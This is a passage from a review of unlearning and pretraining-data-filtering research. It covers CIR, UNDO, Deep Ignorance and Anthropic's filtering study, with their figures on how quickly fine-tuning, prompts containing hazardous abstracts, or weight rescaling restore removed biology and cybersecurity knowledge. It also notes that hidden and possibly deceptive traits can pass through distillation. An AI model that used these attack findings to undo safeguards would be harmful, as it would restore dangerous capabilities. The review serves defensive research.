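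They tuned every unlearning method, including their own, over 30 trials against the same fine-tuning attack they used for the final scores. This makes the comparison fair, but the order is reversed after a release, when the model is fixed and the attacker can tune the attack against it.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

CIR selects directions by a statistical rule, whereas *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) relies on research into how models recall facts. When a prompt names an athlete, MLP blocks in the early layers add information about that person, including their sport, to the activations. Later parts of the network extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Damaging the extraction stage stops the usual answer but leaves the sport in the activations, and another form of question may bring it out.

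The lookup stage was located by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between about layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and only the MLP blocks in those layers were then fine-tuned. The comparison method was causal tracing, an older technique that selects the components with the largest effect on the final answer and tends to favour the extraction stage.

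In one experiment, they trained a model to forget the sport of every basketball player in their dataset. Editing the lookup layers reduced accuracy to 0.2% on the original prompt and 11% on multiple-choice questions. Editing the components chosen by causal tracing left accuracy at 20% and 85%. Training the whole model gave 0% and 20%, so much of the lookup layers' advantage over causal tracing came from avoiding a bad choice of components.

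The same caution applies to the relearning results. Guo and colleagues trained models to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes. About 20% of the forgotten information about the other half returned when they had edited the lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% when they had used causal tracing to choose what to edit. But editing all the weights, or a random selection of them, worked about as well as editing the lookup layers. On a second dataset of more varied facts, no version of the model recovered more than 7%. They took this as a sign that the attack, which lasted only 20 training iterations, was too weak.

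### Locations that go stale

A developer who locates a capability before changing the model assumes that it will stay in the same place during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by repeatedly locating the components that mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The important components changed substantially, even for tasks that the models had already mastered. When they fine-tuned Mistral on arithmetic, updating only the 800 components they had located beforehand worked no better than updating 800 random ones. Updating components located after a trial run of fine-tuning worked much better, but this requires a developer to do the training once beforehand.

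The drift was greater in attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, than in MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills and MLP blocks with knowledge, and argue that methods based on location have looked successful because researchers mostly tested them on knowledge. Even for knowledge, the benefit was small. After unlearning WMDP biology, accuracy was 26% when they trained only the located components, 28% with random components and 31% with all components. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, training located components and training random ones gave almost identical results.

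These experiments included no relearning attack, and CIR recomputes its directions after every pass, so the experiments don't contradict CIR's results. They are more relevant to the work of Guo and colleagues, who located the lookup layers only once, and to any attempt to extend these methods from facts to skills. If a skill can move during fine-tuning, an attacker's training might rebuild it in components that the developer never changed. With methods that assign a capability to particular weights during pretraining, developers don't have to find it afterwards.

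### Listed facts and small attacks

CIR and its successors are the best evidence so far that removal after training can last even when it takes little compute, but they have removed only short lists of facts. Sondej and Yang started with 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions whose answers were under 60 characters, and kept those that the model answered better than chance. The forget set stated every fact that the test covered.

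WMDP was meant for unlearning that spreads to related, more dangerous knowledge. Unlearning should spread much less when a method succeeds by sparing neighbouring facts. It may not even carry over to a translation of the same sentence. The update for the Paris sentence overlapped by 54% with the update for its German version, but by only 16% with the Russian and 4% with the Portuguese.

A developer would therefore have to list the dangerous facts, possibly in several languages. A million facts at 2.2 seconds each would take one GPU less than a month, so computation wouldn't be the obstacle. Sondej and Yang expect the bottleneck to be the list, which would take experts a great deal of work and would be dangerous to publish. The damage to other abilities might also rise above 0.1% with thousands of times as many facts.

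The models had between 7 and 16 billion parameters, and the largest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, uses only 2.4 billion of its 15.7 billion for each token. The models came from different families, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of size.

The attacks were also small compared with those on filtered models. In the tests of CIR and MCU on WMDP, the attacker had about 270 to 490 short sentences, probably fewer than 10,000 words, and repeated them up to 100 times. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens for each domain. Unlearning research usually uses small attacks. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* explains that the test is meant to measure how easily the behaviour returns, not how much computation an attacker used. But Fan and colleagues found that new passages undid SAM faster than repeated ones, and a real attacker could collect thousands of virology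 papers.

A closer comparison would fine-tune a CIR-treated model and a filtered one on the same millions of tokens of virology text, leaving out the test answers. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, from within Lee and colleagues' team, questions whether robust unlearning of a finished model is possible at all, and the CIR results can't settle that without such a comparison.

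## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one: UNDO

CIR, TAR and the other methods described so far all edit the weights that learned the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues instead train new weights to imitate an unlearned model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The case for it rests on an experiment that tested the best result any method could achieve by changing only a model's outputs.

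### Two students of the same oracle

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model to give different outputs on the forget set. If they worked perfectly, its outputs would match those of an oracle, a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues trained such oracles to test whether matching their outputs would be enough to prevent fine-tuning from restoring the capability.

They did this in two settings. For language, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter reference model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle of the same size on English alone. For arithmetic, they trained a 300-million-parameter reference model on all four operations, using equations and word problems mixed with English text. The oracle's arithmetic data covered only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division.

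In each setting, two students then learned to imitate the oracle. One started from the reference model's weights, so it already had the unwanted capability, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on text from the full dataset, including the forget domain, but their target at each position was the oracle's set of probabilities for the next token. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

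KL = sum over tokens v of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability the oracle gives to token v, and q(v) is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the oracle.

It fell almost to zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the forget domain for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. The student that started from the reference model relearned the forget domain much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the oracle. This pattern held at all ten learning rates they tested.

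The students had the same architecture, teacher and data, and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Models with the same outputs can therefore differ in latent capability. The effect of fine-tuning depends on how a model's outputs would change if its weights changed, which can't be determined from its current outputs.

This is a more general problem than the failure of RMU, which one could blame on a crude loss function. Here the training target was as good as a target based on outputs can be, and the capability still came back quickly. Comparing the two students' ordinary answers wouldn't have revealed the difference either. (The match was close but not exact, and Lee and colleagues measured it on ordinary text, so unusual prompts might still have told the students apart.)

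### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer who had an oracle would simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a teacher that a developer could actually make, in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model.
2. Train a randomly initialised student with the same architecture to match the unlearned model's outputs on the pretraining data.

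The researchers tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and MaxEnt, which evens out the model's predictions on forget text. In the language setting, 100 steps of MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45. The student still trains on Korean text during distillation, but the teacher's predictions for it contain almost nothing to learn, so the developer doesn't have to find and delete that text.

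The distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it imitated with all three unlearning methods and in both settings, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor, with accuracy of 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. A teacher that still shows some of the capability can pass it on to the student. In a separate trial, the team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, and a student distilled from it remained vulnerable to relearning.

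The student trained for as many steps as the original model, so the method takes about as much compute as a second pretraining run. Its advantage over filtering the data and retraining is that the developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also suits developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since applying unlearning to the teacher first would add little compute.

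### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model, and distillation repairs it. The damage follows a simple formula:

perturbed weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · N

The suppressed weights are those of the unlearned model, and N is random noise of the kind commonly used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the suppressed weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. When α is 0, the unlearned model is unchanged. When α and β are both 1, the student starts as a new random network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

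With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the values Lee and colleagues used in their main comparison, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Noise contributes only 0.012 of that, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights.

Distillation continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once. Raising α made the student more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, resistance grew roughly in line with the amount of training, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55. β mattered much less.

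Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Closing half of the robustness gap between the unlearned model and the retrained one took around 30% of the retraining compute.

These percentages are shares of training steps. In distillation, the teacher also has to process every batch, which adds roughly a third to the computation in each step if the two models are the same size. With equal batch sizes, 60–80% of the steps would therefore take about 80–107% of the computation. UNDO also requires a model that has already been pretrained, so it saves money only for a developer who discovers after pretraining that a capability must be removed.

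UNDO also did better than methods designed for robustness that use less compute. Lee and colleagues compared it with SAM and RepNoise, among others, after 40 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for 500 steps undid much of the protection from SAM and RepNoise, while UNDO stayed close to retraining on filtered data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that also mixes trained weights with random ones, and reports slow relearning in image classifiers made to unlearn 30% or 50% of their training images.

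### A weaker result on Gemma-2-2B

These experiments used tiny models. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They used MaxEnt or RMU to make the model unlearn each subject, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0.

With β at 0, the method adds no noise and multiplies every weight by 0.75. This destroys no information, because dividing by 0.75 would restore the weights. Any removal has to happen during distillation, when training moves the weights to repair the damage.

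UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in both subjects. Lee and colleagues used the most effective of several attacks against each method and ran every attack they had on UNDO, so the comparison didn't favour their own method. However, the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and UNDO no longer had a clear lead, because other methods reached a similar balance between retained ability and recovered knowledge.

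More damage would probably have increased the resistance, but the model could not recover from it:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so α = 0.6, which had worked well for Korean and arithmetic, left Gemma with no measurable general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining, and did not have Google's original data. In the small models, repairing the damage from α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, 35% would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used, and distilling the largest models would cost far more. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale. The effect of model size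 is also unclear, because the three models also differed in subject, damage and amount of distillation.

### Could robust unlearning ever be cheap?

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, later drew a broader conclusion in a personal post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. Lee suspects that no method will remove a capability from a finished model both robustly and cheaply. The argument runs as follows:

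1. Training builds whatever structure helps a network predict text, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. A capability is not a separate part that a developer can cut out.
2. Unlearned models relearn quickly because this structure survives. Fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the outputs.
3. Robust removal therefore means rebuilding the structure, at a cost proportional to how much of it has to change.

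Lee presents this as intuition rather than proof, and makes an exception for future models that are sparse and fully interpretable. Lee also considers damage necessary but not sufficient, because the developer still has to repair the model and check that the capability doesn't return.

How much structure a capability shares with others seems to depend on the capability. CIR's resistance to fine-tuning is evidence that some facts can be separated from related knowledge with little damage. The evidence from Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, is more mixed. They score each weight by its size and by how active its input is on forget text compared with retain text, then set the weights most specific to the forget text to zero. Nearly every weight has some importance for both kinds of text, which fits Lee's account, but the relative importance varies enough between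 weights for this pruning to have a lasting effect.

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pruning lowered accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retained material left it at 41.7%. The same attack raised an RMU model from 47.9% to 55.2%. Fine-tuning cannot change a weight whose input stays inactive on the attacker's text, so the pruned weights had little chance to recover. An attacker with forget-set text would activate those inputs, which should weaken the protection. Pruning only partly separated the forgotten material from the model's other knowledge, since it also cut the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8% and left the cybersecurity score well above chance.

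Fast relearning is only indirect evidence that structure survived unlearning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that the speed of relearning can change while a model's outputs and the information it contains stay the same. They also construct a model that contains no information about the correct answers but learns them in a single step. For the same reason, slow relearning, including in UNDO's results, is ambiguous evidence that the structure was removed.

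Surviving knowledge is still the most natural explanation for the oracle-matching result. But unlike the other student, the one that relearned quickly had also been through a full pretraining run before distillation. A third student, pretrained on English and an unrelated language before imitating the oracle, would have shown how much of the faster relearning came from extra training in general. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on relearning speed. Their results support Lee's second step for knowledge from pretraining, but not for the random birthdays.

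Theory appears to lend some support to the claim about compute. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that an unlearning method whose guarantee holds for every possible training algorithm can do no better than retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. A procedure that guarantees a good model after a fixed number of steps from any starting weights would also work from useless weights. It would then be a way of training from scratch, so it couldn't be much faster than retraining. The paper calls this a tension, not a strict impossibility.

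*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the order of the training data can affect the result of unlearning. When two simple regression models learn the same data in different orders and then unlearn by gradient ascent, their behaviour diverges exponentially fast, so they cannot both end up equivalent to the same retrained model.

None of this establishes Lee's conclusion. The theorems concern guarantees that ignore how the model was trained, or equivalence to a retrained model. Capability removal only requires that relearning be about as hard for an attacker as learning from scratch. A model could meet that standard and still differ from the retrained one in many other ways. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* acknowledges that methods without such a guarantee may work in practice.

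The best evidence that compute must rise in proportion to robustness is UNDO's own trade-off between the two, but UNDO shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so this trade-off is for untargeted damage. Damage aimed at the right weights might take much less compute. One commenter on the paper's announcement guessed that targeted noise could achieve almost complete removal with 1% of pretraining compute, and the team agreed that the idea was promising. Even if Lee is right that the compute needed depends on how much structure has to change, removing an isolated fact may require changing very little. Pessimism about compute is more convincing for broad skills, where no low-compute method has yet withstood a large attack.

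### Is the teacher just a data filter?

The same commenter also proposed a simpler explanation for why distillation works. An RMU model behaves roughly as if it contained a detector, producing noise when text looks harmful and predicting normally otherwise. Distilling from it would then be much like filtering out harmful text with a classifier and training on the rest. A developer could train such a classifier on the same few labelled examples, so needing few labels would not give UNDO an advantage over filtering.

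Members of the team answered that a teacher can reveal a capability even on harmless text. Suppose a model has learned that a company has data centres in two towns, and the developer wants to hide one of them. Deleting every sentence about that town from the distillation text leaves harmless sentences about the other. Where one of those sentences names the other town, an ordinary teacher gives both towns a high probability, so the student learns about both. In a preliminary experiment with short stories, a student distilled on filtered text still acquired the unwanted ability. Filtering worked with Korean and English, where the contexts are very different.

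This is a good reason not to distil from an untreated teacher, but it doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining on filtered text, which has no teacher to leak anything. The team also replied that a developer can test and improve an unlearned teacher before paying for distillation, whereas a filter's effect on the finished model becomes clear only after training. The commenter answered that a developer can also check a classifier cheaply on sample texts. The published experiments compare UNDO only with perfect filtering, so to settle the matter someone would have to train one student from an unlearned teacher and another on text filtered with the same labels, then attack both.

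Leakage from the teacher also weakens one of Lee's supporting arguments. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Earlier work had found this only when the two models started from the same weights, and Lee took that as a reason to expect a freshly initialised student not to inherit the teacher's hidden traits, possibly including deceptive aims. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can pass between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. The traits were preferences, so the finding doesn't contradict the slow relearning of Korean, but a developer can't assume that random starting weights will stop a student from inheriting a teacher's hidden traits.

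## Deep Ignorance: a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO only with perfect filtering, which isn't possible in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested an imperfect filter for biology. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed documents related to hazardous biology from a web-sized collection of text and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training, but could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt supplied the information.

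### A keyword list and a classifier

All the models had the same architecture. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then went through a final stage, called annealing, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total, so the filter was the only deliberate difference between the models. Training one model took about five days on 128 GPUs.

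The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.3 70B search papers from the WMDP biology forget set for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers and kept 6,178, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics". This stage flags any document that contains at least two of the terms, and it flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

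The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set that included web pages, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. To recover some of the harmless text, the second stage runs each flagged document through a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, and restores those classified as harmless. This cut the share of annealing data removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

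O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on two versions of the filter. Both use only the blocklist on the pretraining data. On the annealing data, the strong filter again uses only the blocklist, while the weak filter uses both stages. Both versions remove whole documents, so one hazardous paragraph can exclude a long and otherwise useful article from the training data. Filters that delete individual tokens avoid this.

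In the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) estimate that the weak filter took 0.61% as much computation as training one model, or 0.83% with both stages used throughout. Llama models used most of that computation to label and rewrite documents for training the classifier. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the overhead in GPU time was larger. The full filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. But filtering a given set of documents takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model being trained, so its share should fall for larger models.

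### Scores before any attack

A model can raise its WMDP score by guessing well. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

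| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. That remaining margin may come partly from skill at multiple-choice tests and partly from knowledge that got past the filter or that the model inferred from ordinary biology. The filtered models' lower scores don't come from unfamiliarity with the format. When O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by two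 points, so the gap stayed the same.

The general scores show almost no loss from filtering. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. EleutherAI says in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the study, that it was surprised that removing around a tenth of the data did so little harm. It took this as a sign that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

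However, even the unfiltered model had not learned much. O'Brien and colleagues could afford only enough training to bring it past 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, where Zephyr-7B scores about 64%. Training on far more text would also expose a model to far more of whatever the filter misses.

For comparison, Deep Ignorance also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Che and colleagues' study calls this method representation rerouting, and it did best there before attacks. It trains small added matrices so that the model's activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. A second version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and then trains against it. Before any fine-tuning, both circuit-broken models and the filtered ones withheld hazardous biology knowledge about equally well.

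### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The models performed differently after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each one for two passes over the WMDP forget set, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The set contains 24,453 papers, including those the questions came from. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA adapters, and averaged the results.

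Circuit breaking failed early in this training, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Training on the hazardous papers raised their scores, but after 10,000 steps their average was still below the unfiltered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. The figure is rough because the earlier safeguards, which typically failed within a few hundred steps, were tested in studies with other models, batch sizes and attack data.

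The filter's protection also did not last all 10,000 steps in every run. EleutherAI later released an attacked copy of the strong-filter model, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. Its model card reports that full fine-tuning had brought it level with the unfiltered model by step 6,500. It scored 43.4% on the stricter multiple-choice questions, up from 34.6%, while the unfiltered model scored 43.0%. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points. By then it had trained on roughly 190 million tokens, or about 0.03% of its pretraining. This was the best checkpoint of the run, so luck may account for some of the score, but an attacker would also keep the best checkpoint. Averaging over four runs hides such a result. Qi and colleagues raised the same objection to the evaluation of TAR.

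All 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much computation, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run several thousand. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text. Because WMDP cost more than $200,000, they estimate that collecting such text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that the expertise to assemble truly dangerous material may be much harder to obtain, but they don't estimate its cost.

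One experiment in Deep Ignorance supports the view that the choice of text matters. It attacked the weak-filter model with 80,000 of the documents that the paper's classifier had rated most hazardous. These restored less capability than the same number of tokens from WMDP papers. However, the WMDP papers are published research that experts selected, and a coding agent could probably do some of the selecting now. Attackers have also undone data filtering in protein models for very little money.

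### Why a model that never learned a subject relearns it slowly

O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. If this is right, circuit breaking only hides the facts, and fine-tuning exposes them all together, as in Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts.

A filtered model has no such store of knowledge to expose. It can answer a question only after training on text that states or implies the answer, so the attack has to teach the subject fact by fact. A model usually needs to train on a fact several times before it can recall it, but any one answer may appear in only a few of the 24,453 papers, and the model trained on each paper twice. The best evidence for this explanation is that training on Wikipedia text restored nothing, since irrelevant text can remove a wrapper but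 can't teach virology.

The University of Oxford (2025) overstated the result when it announced that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The model could still process text and had considerable knowledge of general biology, which is a fair basis for learning more.

The apparent speed of relearning also depends on the measure used. Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.10 million tokens of biomedical papers to undo document filtering in a model with a billion parameters, nearly 2,000 times fewer than the 190 million here. But they measured the average prediction error on such papers. Much of that error probably comes from unfamiliar vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up from a few dozen articles, whereas answering multiple-choice questions about particular findings requires knowing those findings. The two studies also differ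 in subject, filter and model size, so the gap doesn't show that larger models are harder to attack.

Rosati and colleagues dispute that missing knowledge explains the slow recovery at all. They attacked the strong-filter model after a change that leaves all its outputs the same. The attention mechanism multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so multiplying every query weight by 8 and dividing every key weight by 8 cancels out. It does, however, alter how far each training step changes the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned on WMDP biology for 293 steps and measured accuracy on held-out questions:

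| Model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed more than half of the gap, and the opposite change made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which seems too strong. Their comparison rescales only the filtered model so that it learns faster, but an attacker would look for the fastest-learning version of each model. The averages also come from only three runs, which varied by several points, and those runs used plain gradient descent. The attack reported on EleutherAI's model card used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But the experiment does show, in a working language model, that relearning can slow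 down without any loss of knowledge, as they proved.

### Information supplied in the prompt

The main weakness O'Brien and colleagues found is that the filtered models can use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. On the closed-book version of the test, which gave only the question, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the open-book version, which also included the abstract, they nearly matched the unfiltered model.

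This is unsurprising, since the filter removed facts about viruses but not the ability to read a scientific abstract. It matters because many models can now search the web and add what they find to their own prompts. The test was easier than real use, because the prompt always included the right passage and nothing misleading. The questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The study didn't test whether a filtered model could plan a laboratory procedure with the help of twenty papers, which is much harder than finding an answer in a paragraph.

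In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played down the problem. They argued that a model that reads search results adds little, because a person with the same search tool could read them too. O'Brien (2026) withdrew this argument in an autumn forum post, describing it as a product of the chatbot era. O'Brien can code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an agent that can find and use hazardous papers could help even someone able to read them. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, worries that the 2025 paper painted "a too rosy picture", and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

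The same property could be useful in a closed model, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted researcher is using it. In its post, EleutherAI suggests this as a way to keep the legitimate uses of such knowledge.

### Filtering combined with other safeguards

Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. It disrupts the model's processing whenever the text concerns hazardous biology, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering the open-book questions even though the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted attacks better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 solved examples and when the attacker altered the model's activations directly.

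O'Brien and colleagues report that combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to fine-tuning slightly at most. None of their models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract in the prompt. The fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies information that the filter kept out of the training data. Anyone with the weights can do both, so the combination is better suited to closed models.

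Glarou and Jaggi found something similar when they applied RMU to their filtered models. An attacker needed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, and this ratio hardly changed between 113 million and a billion parameters. Suppression during pretraining multiplied the number of tokens needed by up to 20. In their smallest model, suppression also helped without a filter, but combining the two gave more resistance for the same loss of general ability. They suggest that without a filter, ordinary training keeps teaching the medical knowledge that the suppression steps are meant to remove.

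O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false information. They had Claude write two false versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with obvious distortions, and mixed them into the annealing data. The models then relearned hazardous knowledge slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests they showed no improvement over filtering alone, and sometimes had more hazardous knowledge. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

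Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent some kinds of behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, because a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents but can be rude, or willing to help with a crime, without having read any specific text.

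### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. They scored most of them by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are harmful. A perfect classifier scores 1.

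Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but would have cost too much to run on the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. F1 did not reliably predict how well a filter would work. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the pretrained model's score on harmful questions. They had measured F1 on documents written by language models, and they suspect that real web pages were too different.

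Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size. At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' two filters achieved reductions of 42% and 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Accuracy fell by less than three points in Anthropic's experiment because the unfiltered model's score was not far above guessing. Chen and colleagues give that model's size only as "medium".

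The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt chemistry and biology, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The experiment supports the finding that filtering can spare useful knowledge. It doesn't support the finding that filtering resists tampering, because it left to future work the question of how quickly fine-tuning would restore the filtered knowledge.

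## Filtering single tokens: how removal changes as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out whole documents and trained models of only one size. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens and trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. As their models grew, the gap in medical ability between the filtered and unfiltered versions widened, but restoring that ability took a smaller share of the original training.

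The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the largest did badly on biomedical tests after training on ordinary web text. The forget set covered knowledge useful in a clinic, including virology and immunology, but excluded psychiatry, public health and pregnancy.

### Medical words in ordinary documents

Medical information is scattered through text on other subjects. For example, one FineWeb-Edu page about growing vegetables without soil mentions food poisoning from salmonella. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but a document classifier flagged only 18% of all the documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards much harmless text and still leaves many medical passages in place.

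Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology papers.

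They tried two versions. The first, loss masking, changes only the training loss:

L = − sum over tokens i of m_i · log p(x_i | all earlier tokens)

Here m_i is 0 if the classifier marks token x_i as medical and 1 otherwise. Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". Training no longer teaches the model to predict those three words, but the model still uses them as context for predicting "before lunch". It may therefore learn something about catheters from the words that tend to follow "catheter".

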